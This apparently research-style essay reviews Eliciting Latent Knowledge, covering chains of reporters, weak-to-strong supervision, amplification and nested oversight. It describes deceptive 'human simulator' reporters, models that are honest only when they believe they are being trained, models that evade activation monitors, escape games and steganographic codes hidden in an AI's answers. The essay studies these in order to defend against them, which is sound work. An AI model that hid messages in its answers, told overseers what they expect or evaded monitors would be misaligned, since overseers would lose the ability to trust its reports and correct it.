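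The analogy supports only part of ARC's argument. It shows that a network can acquire a second way of working something out while its outputs hardly change, but it provides no evidence about whether a reporter would stay honest. Both methods are compact enough for researchers to describe, so translating them is probably easier than simulating a person. Modular addition also has no fact about which an overseer might be deceived.

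Some apparent jumps are artefacts of how researchers score a model. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers jumps from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

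The objection is sound for all-or-nothing scores, but it does less to explain away the copying circuit, which researchers can see in the network's internal patterns of attention. More importantly for a chain, the same reasoning means that a smooth rise in a score does not prove that the network's workings changed smoothly.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for transitions inside a language model as well as in its scores. It picks out critical checkpoints by tracking task accuracy and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. It then learns a dictionary of features across those checkpoints and sorts the features into ones that appear, persist or vanish. A developer could use such signals to place the links of a chain closer together around a transition. But the signals may not reveal a mode with very low weight, because it would barely affect accuracy or the overall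 similarity of activations.

### Interpreting the predictor while it trains

Concepts that are hard to find in a finished network may be easier to notice as they form. One proposal from the discussion of ELK is to interpret the predictor throughout its training and record when each concept appears. People would first try to understand an early, simple version completely. The reporter would then learn from experts in interpreting networks and answer questions about particular parts of the predictor instead of about diamonds.

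For each part of the predictor, the reporter would see the current weights and activations, the earlier versions with their interpretations, and the data the predictor was just trained on or will be trained on next. If the next batch contains many cats, the reporter can check for a new part that recognises cats. A reporter that learns only from an overseer's answers could, in principle, reinterpret the predictor's state in whatever way makes those answers true, and a record of where each concept came from makes this harder. The reporter would still copy any systematic mistakes the experts made, and a sudden reorganisation of the predictor's concepts could break the record.

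Such a record needs a way to recognise the same feature across checkpoints. Researchers often break activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of simple features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that separate dictionaries for each checkpoint are difficult to match, because dictionaries that start from different random numbers learn partly different features, so it fits one dictionary to all checkpoints. Each feature keeps the same label throughout training, but its direction and strength can change between checkpoints. When a new feature forms, its strength grows from zero. The study applies this method only to the last step of a language model, which turns the model's internal state into scores for possible next words.

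ARC's later work takes up part of the same idea. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers searching for an explanation of a model in parallel with the search for the model itself. The explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish a model that predicts a face on camera because a person is there from one that expects someone to tamper with the camera. If training proceeds by small random changes, the argument needs to hold at every step:

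size of the change to the explanation ≤ size of the change to the model

This resembles the premise of the chain, which requires an honest update to be simpler than a switch to simulation. ARC's later argument instead compares the explanation with the model and doesn't involve a human simulator. This difference may help with a new mode of prediction. When M_6 acquires a list of gliders, the mode's weight may be only 1%, but the machinery for tracking gliders is already a substantial addition to the model, so an explanation could grow by the same amount without breaking the rule.

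ARC found an exception in the Game of Life. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in what happens might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation larger than the model. ARC answered that such a pattern can matter only if it often arises by chance when the model runs, so a search using as much computation as the model should find it too. ARC called the general claim plausible but had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

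By 2026, this had become the centre of ARC's research. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director describes a plan to find explanations by gradient descent, use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and train the model against any predicted bad behaviour. ARC now hopes to learn an explanation with roughly as many parameters as the model over the course of training. This plan also involves interpreting a network as it learns, but it would not produce a record that people can read, because an explanation with a trillion parameters would not name each concept for an overseer. The director gives a below 50% chance that finding explanations is practical, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

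### Whether trained honesty lasts

If honest systems stay honest as they improve, as the optimistic view holds, a developer might not need any of these tools. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's director, gives a reason for doubt. Penalising the bad behaviour that developers catch may produce models that try harder to avoid the penalty, and the director thinks evidence from the last few years has made this outcome look more likely. Such a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

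Comparing successive releases of a model is at best a rough test of the optimistic view. Suppose a new release more often failed to mention that a missing file had blocked its work. Many things might have changed between the two finished products, so the comparison would not isolate what happens when a developer slightly adapts an honest reporter. The user can also check whether a file is missing, whereas the reporter in ELK matters most when nobody can check what it reports.

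Training may also fail to make honesty general in the first place. For example, *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training models on true conclusions about one subject made them no more honest about other subjects than training them on false conclusions did. If a reporter is honest in only some situations at first, later training has little honesty to preserve in the others.

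A developer can keep a probe from before a change to find out whether the model has lost information or only stopped reporting it. For example, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes on the unmodified model using 1,600 statements, half of them false, about translations, numbers, general facts and cities. It keeps only the layers where a probe's AUROC on those statements is at least 0.95, and it checks that the probes generalize before applying them to later checkpoints.

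Even such a probe could fail to detect dishonesty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes that researchers fit in situations where a model answers truthfully. The correct answer is then the same as the answer the model is about to give, so the probe may have learned to detect either one. If the model later becomes dishonest, a probe for the truth would reveal it, but a probe for the model's coming answer would match its false answers and miss the dishonesty. Including cases in which the model is known to answer falsely would distinguish the two.

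The same work cites findings that probes for deception stayed effective after reinforcement learning on the kind of task they were trained for, but got worse on other kinds. It also cites Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found in experiments that monitors reading a model's activations word by word became highly vulnerable once training rewarded the model for evading them. The ordinary chain avoids that pressure because it trains each predictor to forecast observations, not to get favorable reports. The pressure would return if a developer then trained the predictor until the reporter stopped flagging problems.

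## Letting each model's answers train the next

A developer can also use each reporter's answers, instead of its weights, to help make the next reporter honest. Once R_k seems honest, it labels a large set of cases, and the developer trains R_(k+1) on those labels. People then have to label cases only for R_1. Because the reporters share only questions and answers, their predictors don't need to represent the same concept in the same place.

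An honest R_k can also label cases that people would get wrong. The table shows how different reporters for M_(k+1) would answer "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" when an honest R_k supplies the labels.

| Case | Label from R_k | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Simulator of R_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft that M_k understands but people miss | No | No | Yes | No |
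| Theft that only M_(k+1) understands | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

When M_k detects a theft that people miss, R_k's label penalises the human simulator, whereas an ordinary overseer's label would have rewarded it. But when only M_(k+1) detects the theft, R_k honestly reports M_k's mistaken conclusion, and training penalises an honest reporter for M_(k+1) for contradicting it. Only a simulator of R_k matches every label. It would reveal only the thefts that M_k could detect, so a chain of such reporters would never reveal more than the first predictor could detect. The method is useful only if R_(k+1) becomes more truthful than the labels it learns from.

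### Overseers a step ahead

Paul Christiano's earlier proposals relied on an overseer somewhat more capable than the model it trains, but giving the right rewards is hard even for a more capable overseer. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers a strong agent, B, that rewards a weaker agent, A, for its actions. Maximising the reward is the same as doing what B wants only if the reward is an "efficient estimate" of an action's value relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict how the reward will be wrong. If A invents one of the 300 references in a report, for example, A knows which one is fake, but B would have to check them all. An honest reporter that read A's internal state could identify the fake reference for B.

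Iterated amplification is a way to keep the overseer more capable than the model being trained. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert splits a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The expert with several copies is always modestly more capable than one copy alone, so the training target improves as the model does. If every answer draws on two others, ten rounds would approximate the work of about 1,000 experts.

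The researchers tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding where an item ends up when the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times. An expert could split the 64-shuffle question by asking where the item is after 32 shuffles, then where another 32 would take it. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the "expert" was a hand-written program, and the researchers acknowledged that the tests did not show whether people can split up real questions.

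Amplification can also multiply mistakes. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the expert combines ten of its answers. If one harmful answer is enough to make the combined answer harmful, that will happen about 10% of the time. If a new model learns to reproduce the combined answers and the expert combines ten of its answers in the same way, the result will be harmful 63% of the time.

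In a chain of reporters, a person working with many copies of R_k would oversee R_(k+1). That team might understand a theft that a single R_k would miss. Without the team, R_k would have to train a stronger reporter on its own.

### Weak models as supervisors

Researchers at OpenAI tested this less favourable arrangement in 2023 and published the work at a conference the following year. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

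share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that does no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and covered a ten-million-fold range of training compute. The student almost always did better than its supervisor, by a margin that depended on the task. The group also tried a chain, which they called bootstrapping, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. Each model labelled data for the next.

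| Task | Share recovered in one step | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | None |

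In chess, the share recovered fell as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so several small steps did better than one large one. On the other tasks the share stayed level or rose, so smaller steps helped little, even where recovery was poor at every gap size. These results give modest support for building a chain. Burns and colleagues left open whether a longer chain would suffer from model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on other models' output.

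These results may depend on the students having seen many of the tasks discussed on the internet, which would make the right answers easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues therefore used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images alone. These students still recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student can fit its labels by answering truthfully or by predicting what its supervisor would say, and the two methods give different answers only where the supervisor is wrong. The paper's longer first version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), explicitly connects predicting the supervisor with the human simulator. The researchers know the right answers in these experiments, so they can measure this counterpart of human simulation by counting how often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes.

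With ordinary fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which shows that the students were copying some of the supervisors' mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its student agrees with it 85% of the time. The supervisor is wrong on 30% of the questions, but the student disagrees on only 15%, so it repeats at least half of the supervisor's mistakes.

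Copying also increased during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked, a point the researchers could find only with the correct answers, raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on chatbot replies and 15 on language questions.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. But Burns and colleagues warned that this may not hold when the supervisors are people. Their students had never been trained to predict what a small language model would say, whereas a model trained on much of the internet has had a lot of practice predicting what people say. Human overseers' mistakes may therefore be easy for a capable model to imitate, and in the team's early experiments,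 mistakes that were easier to imitate led to worse results.

The group reduced copying by rewarding the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. This method works when the student already tends to give the right answer. A reporter that already tends to say what a person would believe might only become more confident in doing so.

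Training on flawed labels made the truth easier to extract from the student's activations. A linear probe trained on correct answers scored 72% on the original model and 78% on a student trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers. So even a student that copies mistakes may represent the truth more clearly than before, though training the probe still requires correct answers.

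### A longer chain with a filter

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a longer chain of Qwen3 language models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model labelled chess puzzles for the next. The main addition was a filter, a small network that takes the labelling model's activations after it has answered and estimates whether the answer is correct. The next model is trained only on the answers with the highest estimates.

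The table shows how many test puzzles the largest model solved after different kinds of training.

| How the 14-billion-parameter model was trained | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One step from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| One step from the smallest model, with filter | 44.1% |
| One step from the 8-billion-parameter model, with filter | 46.1% |
| Chain, with filter | 48.2% |
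| Correct answers for the same number of puzzles | 40.0% |

The chain added one percentage point without the filter and four with it. Using the filter with the chain added nine points over the chain alone. The smallest model found the best move in only 6.9% of puzzles, but about 95% of the answers the filter kept were correct.

Students could do better on another model's labels than on correct answers, mostly because of which puzzles the filter chose. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filter's selection but replaced every label with the official answer, the score in the one-step experiment fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, but this helped explain the gains only for the smaller students.

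A similar filter could help a chain of reporters by removing many of the labels that penalise an honest R_(k+1) for knowing more than R_k. However, the filter has to learn from cases with known answers, which in chess came from the same collection of puzzles. When the researchers trained a filter on one set of maths problems and used it on a harder set, only 69% of the answers it kept were right, and filters did even worse when the type of task changed. The filter also tends to keep easy cases, so in the SmartVault it might discard the complicated plans that the owner most needs to learn about.

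A stronger model can also end up worse than the weaker one that trained it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares students that learn a supervisor's written reasoning with students that learn only its final answers. On a set of school maths problems, the students scored 75.2% with the reasoning and 13.6% without it. Without the reasoning, the stronger models did worse than their weak supervisors. A chain of reporters that passes on only "yes" and "no" may therefore lose much of what each reporter could teach the next.

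### When mistakes shrink and when they grow

Whether mistakes die out along a chain depends on how many each reporter copies and how many it adds. Let e_k be the share of cases that R_k gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the next reporter copies, and a the share of all cases in which it makes a new mistake. Then

e_(k+1) = c × e_k + a

If c and a stay the same and c is below 1, the error rate approaches a / (1 − c), however bad the first reporter was. Suppose R_1 is wrong in 10% of cases and each link adds new mistakes in 1% (a = 0.01). If reporters copy half of the old mistakes (c = 0.5), the error rate falls towards 2%. If they copy 90%, it stays at 10%. If they copy all of them, it reaches 30% after 20 links.

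Theoretical work suggests that more data does not stop a student from copying its supervisor's errors. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training a strong model on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, one that approaches the right answer as the data grow. The supervisor's bias remains, the student's own bias from earlier training may remain too, and the two do not generally cancel. If R_k always misjudges a certain reflection in the glass, the student will learn that mistake more thoroughly from a million labels than from a thousand.

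*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a student's error and attributes the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. It recommends using an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor (one whose confidence matches how often it is right) and not training the student for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This is the hopeful case for a chain, in which each student's disagreements with its supervisor correct the supervisor's mistakes.

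The average error rate can be misleading here. Suppose that 1% of cases involve tampering that every reporter in the chain misses, and that each reporter corrects half of its predecessor's other mistakes. After two steps, the overall error rate has fallen from 10% to about 3%, which looks like success. But c is still 1 for the tampering, the only mistake that makes the owner lose the diamond.

*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows another way bias can build up. It suggests obtaining long-range forecasts through a chain of short ones. For example, in August a model predicts what it will say in September about a November election. In September, the developer rewards it according to how close that prediction was, and the process continues until the election settles the final forecast.

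If the model lacks the skill to forecast the election, that error enters only once, however long the chain is, but if it predicts that its next forecast will lean in a certain direction, the distortion enters at every step. How fast this bias grows depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which penalises the square of the error, it grows linearly, for example by one percentage point per step, or ten points in ten steps. Under a logarithmic score it can grow exponentially. For example, multiplying a small probability by 1.2 at each step would turn 1% into about 6% after ten steps.

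Recursive forecasting has two protections that a chain of reporters lacks. Training penalises the bias at each step, because the prediction fails to match the next forecast, and the election result corrects the last forecast. In a chain of reporters, when R_(k+1) copies a mistake from R_k, the two agree, so training does not correct it. The chain has reliable answers only at its start. It would also have some at its end if the owner could eventually open the vault and look, but a measurement that someone has tampered with would not help. Arun makes the same point about recursive forecasting, with the example of a stolen diamond and a picture placed in front of the camera.

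### Oversight in several stages

The chains discussed so far lose accuracy when a student copies or adds mistakes. A chain of overseers may also face a model that is trying to deceive them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this as a contest between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape oversight. They rated language models in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is

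p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

so a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage.

We can use the formula to find the best number of stages. Suppose the target model is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, each point of general ability adds one point in either role, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. These figures are invented for illustration.

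| Number of stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 13% |
| 5 | 76% | 25% |
| 10 | 85% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 8% |

Making the steps smaller helps at first but eventually does harm. Even with no gap in ability, the Guard would lose one game in eleven, so every extra stage adds a risk that smaller steps cannot remove. ARC's inductive argument has no such minimum risk. Once the honest update is simpler than a switch to simulation, training that always finds the simplest reporter will produce an honest one every time. If real training has even a small fixed chance of going wrong at each stage, the developer has a reason not to make the steps as small as possible.

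Engels and colleagues measured the ratings in four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden enemy, and in Debate, a judge chooses between two arguments. Backdoor Code involves finding a hidden flaw in a program, and Wargames simulates an AI's escape from a company. For a target rated 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that oversight with the best number of stages would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is not reassuring, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

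In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, the model hiding the flaw gained more from extra ability than the model looking for it. A developer would want extra ability to affect reporting as it affected Debate, but the games do not show whether it would. The researchers played only single stages and calculated the rest. They also told the Houdinis to behave deceptively, whereas a reporter can become a human simulator without trying to deceive anyone.

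### A small risk at every link

The same multiplication applies to honesty. If each link has a 2% chance of losing it, if the links are independent and if no later link restores it, the chance that it survives 20 links is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. To have a 95% chance of an honest reporter after 20 links, the developer would need to reduce the risk at each link to about 0.26%.

Smaller steps help only when the risk per link falls faster than the size of the step. Halving each step doubles the number of links to 40. If this also halves the risk per link, to 1%, the chance of success is still 67%. If it cuts the risk to a quarter, or 0.5%, the chance rises to 82%.

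The links' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the links share training methods, network designs and often labels. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a similar reason to expect correlated mistakes from AI systems that do alignment research. Their shared weights, data and training processes may make their output more alike than the work of different people.

Correlation between failures at different links can make a long chain more likely to succeed than the simple calculation implies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the training method is sound and never loses honesty, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and loses honesty at 20% of links. The risk at the first link is still 2%, but the chance of surviving 20 links is now about 90%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the method is sound. But parallel chains built with the same method would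 offer little protection, because nearly all of them will fail if the method is flawed.

The risk may also rise along the chain, as predictors learn more about people and find new ways to predict. Suppose it is 0.5% at each of the first 15 links and 6.5% at each of the last five. A developer who measured only the early links would expect a 90% chance of success after 20, but the true chance would be 66%. Better-informed overseers can check only the early links, so a developer could easily make this error.

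When one reporter's answers train the next, a failure in the first also makes a failure in the second more likely. If R_6 wrongly calls some thefts safe, training on those labels penalises R_7 for answering honestly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. A developer who retrains a reporter whenever a check finds a fault may produce the same effect, because the next reporter can still learn the faults that the checks miss.

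### Ever better overseers

In the ELK contest entries that relied on increasingly careful overseers, the developer would train one reporter on all the overseers instead of building a series of reporters. The Alignment Research Center writes H(n) for the nth overseer. H(1) might watch the SmartVault's video once, H(2) might study it frame by frame, and H(3) might have a month and a laboratory. The developer would train the reporter on every overseer from H(1) up to H(N), where H(N) is the best one available.

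ARC objected that the reporter may learn to simulate some H(M), an overseer better than any in the training data but still fallible. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than direct translation, nothing in training favours the translator. For example, the reporter might answer like an H(5) who would catch any trick with the video but miss an attack based on physics H(5) had never studied.

Attaching the number n to each label rules out a reporter that always simulates H(M), because such a reporter would not make H(1)'s mistakes. But the reporter may then model how the labels were produced. Suppose the developer has only three overseers and asks the reporter for overseer 1,000's answer. A reporter that models the labelling process might treat a typing error as the most likely explanation for a label marked "1,000" and answer on that assumption.

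The objection also applies to adding more rounds of AI assistance, as in iterated amplification, because ARC's human simulator can imitate people who have had all that help. ARC acknowledged that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to select, or might answer every question correctly. Showing that it is too complex would require a new argument and a way to make that complexity matter when the reporter learns to predict its labels.

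## Making the predictor's internal state smaller or readable

In the schemes described so far, the reporter reads the predictor's latent state, so it has to change whenever that state does. A developer could instead require every predictor to pass information to the reporter in a small or human-readable form that stays much the same from M_1 to M_N. The reporter would then need little updating at any link, even as the predictors grew.

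Making the predictor's state smaller or more readable moves most of the translation out of the reporter but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, a direct translator for M_10 took 2,000 bits. If the reporter reads a summary and takes only 50 bits, whatever writes the summary has to contain roughly the other 1,950. The summary writer can fail in the same way as a reporter, by recording what a person would believe. Moving the translation therefore helps only if it adds a new way for training to favour honesty. Compression schemes try to get this from the size of the summary, while schemes that force the predictor to be readable try to get it from the accuracy of the forecasts, which doesn't depend on any overseer's opinion.

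Forcing readability has a bigger downside than compression, because it changes how the predictor learns and may make the finished system forecast less well. Compression leaves the predictor unchanged, so if training the reporter takes a tenth as much computation as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's training adds only 10% of the predictor's training computation.

### Reading only part of the state

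The easiest way to shrink what the reporter reads is to restrict which values it can use. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation behind the values it reads. This could favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use the earlier values from which the video is derived. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that tears an hour later. The direct translator can report the theft once the predictor has computed it, but the human simulator also needs the predictor to have computed whether the tear will show on the video.

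This penalty fails against a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it has computed either the truth or what people will believe therefore finishes sooner than an honest one.

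A developer could instead let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of values from the predictor's internal state for each question. ARC objected that a predictor might store a list of claims in some internal language, with each fact's place in the list depending on what the predictor happened to process first. An honest reporter limited to fixed places would often miss the fact it needed. Letting the reporter choose its values case by case brings back the earlier problem, because it sometimes takes fewer values to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true.

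### Compressing the state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant listed only as "P", won prizes in ARC's contest by proposing to compress the predictor's state instead of selecting from it. A second network, the compressor, reads the state and produces a smaller one, Z. Training requires Z to contain enough information to answer a chosen set of questions. It also penalises either the size of Z or a third network's success at reconstructing the observations from Z. If Z leaves out the observations, a simulator should have to guess, while a direct translator doesn't need them.

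This would suit a chain well. The size of Z depends on the questions and not on the predictor, so a reporter that can read Z for M_1 might still be able to read it for M_10.

ARC's counterexample is a compressor that first simulates the overseer to work out how likely she would consider each possible set of answers. It then encodes the answers using the most efficient code for those beliefs, which gives short codes to the answers she expects. Everything in Z then follows from the answers, so the third network can't reconstruct the video, but the answers include all of the overseer's mistakes.

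Suppose the overseer is 99% sure that the diamond is safe. The average information in an answer drawn from her beliefs is

−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

(A code can use less than one bit per answer by encoding many answers together.) If thieves tamper half the time, recording whether they did takes a full bit, more than twelve times as much. The table shows how the comparison changes with the share of cases in which a theft fools her.

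| Thefts that fool the overseer | Bits to record the truth | Bits to record her belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of cases | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

On this question, compression favours the simulator only when the overseer is overconfident. If she is 99% sure and right 99% of the time, the honest code and the simulator's code are equally short. But the SmartVault's search may find convincing fakes far more often than she expects. A stronger predictor improves the search, so the pressure towards dishonesty probably grows with each step up in capability. The honest compressor also has to keep facts that the overseer never suspected, which the dishonest one can discard along with everything else in the predictor's state that means nothing to her.

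ARC was not sure that a compressor could always compute this cheat. The most direct method lists every possible world to work out how likely the overseer would consider each set of answers, and even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. In some settings the best code can be approximated with little computation, but assuming this is always possible is a further pessimistic assumption, which is why the proposal won a prize. ARC expected that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others, the same mixture it expected a chain to produce when a predictor acquires a new mode.

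Small steps could help here too if a developer penalised changes to the compressor from one predictor to the next, just as the chain penalises changes to the reporter. But the honest compressor would still need a complete new piece of translation when a new mode appeared. The penalty on the size of Z might even make things worse, because it can favour switching to the overseer's beliefs at a link where the penalty on changes alone would not.

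### Thinking through a model of a person

Another approach is to make the predictor do some of its reasoning in human terms. One proposal from the discussion of ELK uses a frozen imitation of the person who labels the data. After the predictor has worked on a case, an encoder translates its conclusions into beliefs of the imitated person, who reasons from them. A decoder then translates the result back into the predictor's own terms, and the predictor continues. For example, the predictor might run for 30 steps, the imitated person for 30, and the predictor for a final 30. To answer a question, the encoder translates the predictor's final state into the imitated person's beliefs, and the reporter looks up the answer there.

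The reporter hardly has to change from one predictor to the next, because it always reads the same frozen network. All the difficulty moves to the encoder, which has an incentive to be honest. If the encoder gives the imitated person only what a viewer of the video would believe, the person's reasoning adds nothing to what the predictor has already computed, and 30 steps are wasted. If the encoder also provides the information that the diamond has fallen down a shaft, the person's reasoning about what happens next may improve the forecast.

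An encoder could learn to be honest when the predictor needs help and dishonest when the reporter is about to ask a question. To prevent this, the developer would randomly vary when the handover happens and the share of thinking time, and let the imitated person think for a while before each question. A predictor trained with every share from zero to one could then run without the imitated person after training and use the encoder only at the end, so the finished system would not have to be slower.

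The design still fails in the worst case, because the encoder can get useful work out of the imitated person in other ways. It could show the person what dozens of extra cameras would record if they existed. In training, these imaginary videos would be accurate and helpful. But if a thief's trick would have fooled those cameras too, the person would still believe the diamond is safe. The encoder might also set the person's beliefs about the diamond to whatever the overseer would say and use the rest of the network to store its own calculations. The proposal's originator thought it 90% likely that every simple design of this kind has a counterexample.

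ARC described a similar strategy in which the predictor hands part of its work to another AI that reasons within the human model, possibly better than any person could. In the counterexample, the predictor needs the result of a long calculation that has nothing to do with the vault's contents as people understand them, so the reporter invents a scenario. It describes a vault with a computer in the corner running this calculation and an alarm that will sound if the result is even. The other AI then has to do the calculation to predict what happens next. Using the other AI almost entirely for such work would be close to the best possible use of it, but its picture of the vault would then have almost no connection with the real one. The labels need not prevent this, because the imaginary computer can stand in a room where the diamond is exactly where the overseer says it is.

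### Making forecasts depend on the answers

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for making the predictor's forecasts pass through the reporter. The first part of their system takes in the start of the video and answers questions about the scene. The second part selects the questions, receives only the answers, and predicts the rest of the video from them. Overseers' labels train the first part to use ordinary language on cases people understand, while the quality of the forecast trains the whole system.

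If the first part repeats what viewers believe before the fake screen tears, which is that the diamond is on the pedestal, the second part will fail to predict the empty pedestal behind the tear. An honest answer improves the forecast, which creates training pressure towards honesty even though no overseer labelled the case correctly.

This works only for facts that affect the observations. If a theft never shows on any camera, the second part can forecast the video perfectly without knowing about it. The developer also needs enough training cases in which good forecasts depend on something people miss. The restriction may also make the system less accurate, since everything it knows has to pass through questions and answers. The loss in accuracy might be small if a short description in human terms were enough to predict well.

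Many contest entries proposed rewarding answers that help another AI. The most common version trained a second model to guess the predictor's internal values from the reporter's answers. Entrants chose an AI as the recipient because, as ARC pointed out, a human simulator's answers are more useful than honest ones to a person trying to predict the video. The simulator's answers describe a world that works as the person expects and that produces exactly that video.

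### Messages hidden in the answers

Rewarding useful answers encourages the reporter to pack in as much information as it can, and honest answers may not be the best way to do that. The simplest alternative is to hide information in the choice of wording, a form of steganography (hiding a message in ordinary-looking text). If every sentence has four natural phrasings, the choice among them can carry two bits, so 50 sentences can carry 100 bits that no human reader would notice.

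The answers can also carry messages. If the overseer can't tell whether a door is locked, the reporter can answer "yes" or "no" according to a code the two networks share. Suppose such doors are locked 99% of the time. An honest answer then conveys only 0.08 bits on average, while an arbitrary one conveys a full bit. The same two numbers appeared with compression, where the overseer was nearly certain but the facts were unpredictable. A penalty on information and a reward for it can therefore both favour dishonesty, depending on whether the overseer's beliefs or the facts are more predictable.

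Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalising long or unpredictable answers, and questions and answers that don't look like a person's. Other entrants suggested removing everything but the meaning from each answer, or requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. These measures would make it much harder to compute a hidden code. ARC replied that a reporter could still answer some questions either way without contradicting itself. For example, nothing it says about the far side of the moon will contradict what it says about the vault. A developer can avoid such irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is plausible, the observations leave many relevant facts unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered. The reporter could then use its answer about tampering as part of the code. ARC's counterexample had to assume that a reporter could always compute such a code. ARC thought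 this might not be true, so it awarded prizes for the proposals.

### Notes and free bits

One of these entries imagined an AI that, while planning, must regularly write out its internal state as notes in ordinary language and then continue from the notes. A separate model paraphrases each note, which should destroy any message that depends on the wording. The AI also trains on large amounts of video with descriptions, so that understanding language as people do helps it predict.

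Human language may have no words for some of the information the AI needs to store. The proposal therefore adds a few "free bits" with no preset meaning to each note. Training should fill them with the most useful information that language can't express. Researchers then study these bits, for instance by changing one to see how the forecast changes, or by testing examples and counterexamples to find the concept's boundaries. Once they understand a free bit, they add its meaning to the shared language, and training fills the bit with something else.

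This scheme also works step by step, but it changes the language rather than the reporter. Suppose one free bit tracks a surge on a power line that precedes certain camera faults. People could learn to recognise the surge, name it, and ask about it. The overseers' ontology would grow along with the predictor's, and no reporter would have to translate between two very different ontologies.

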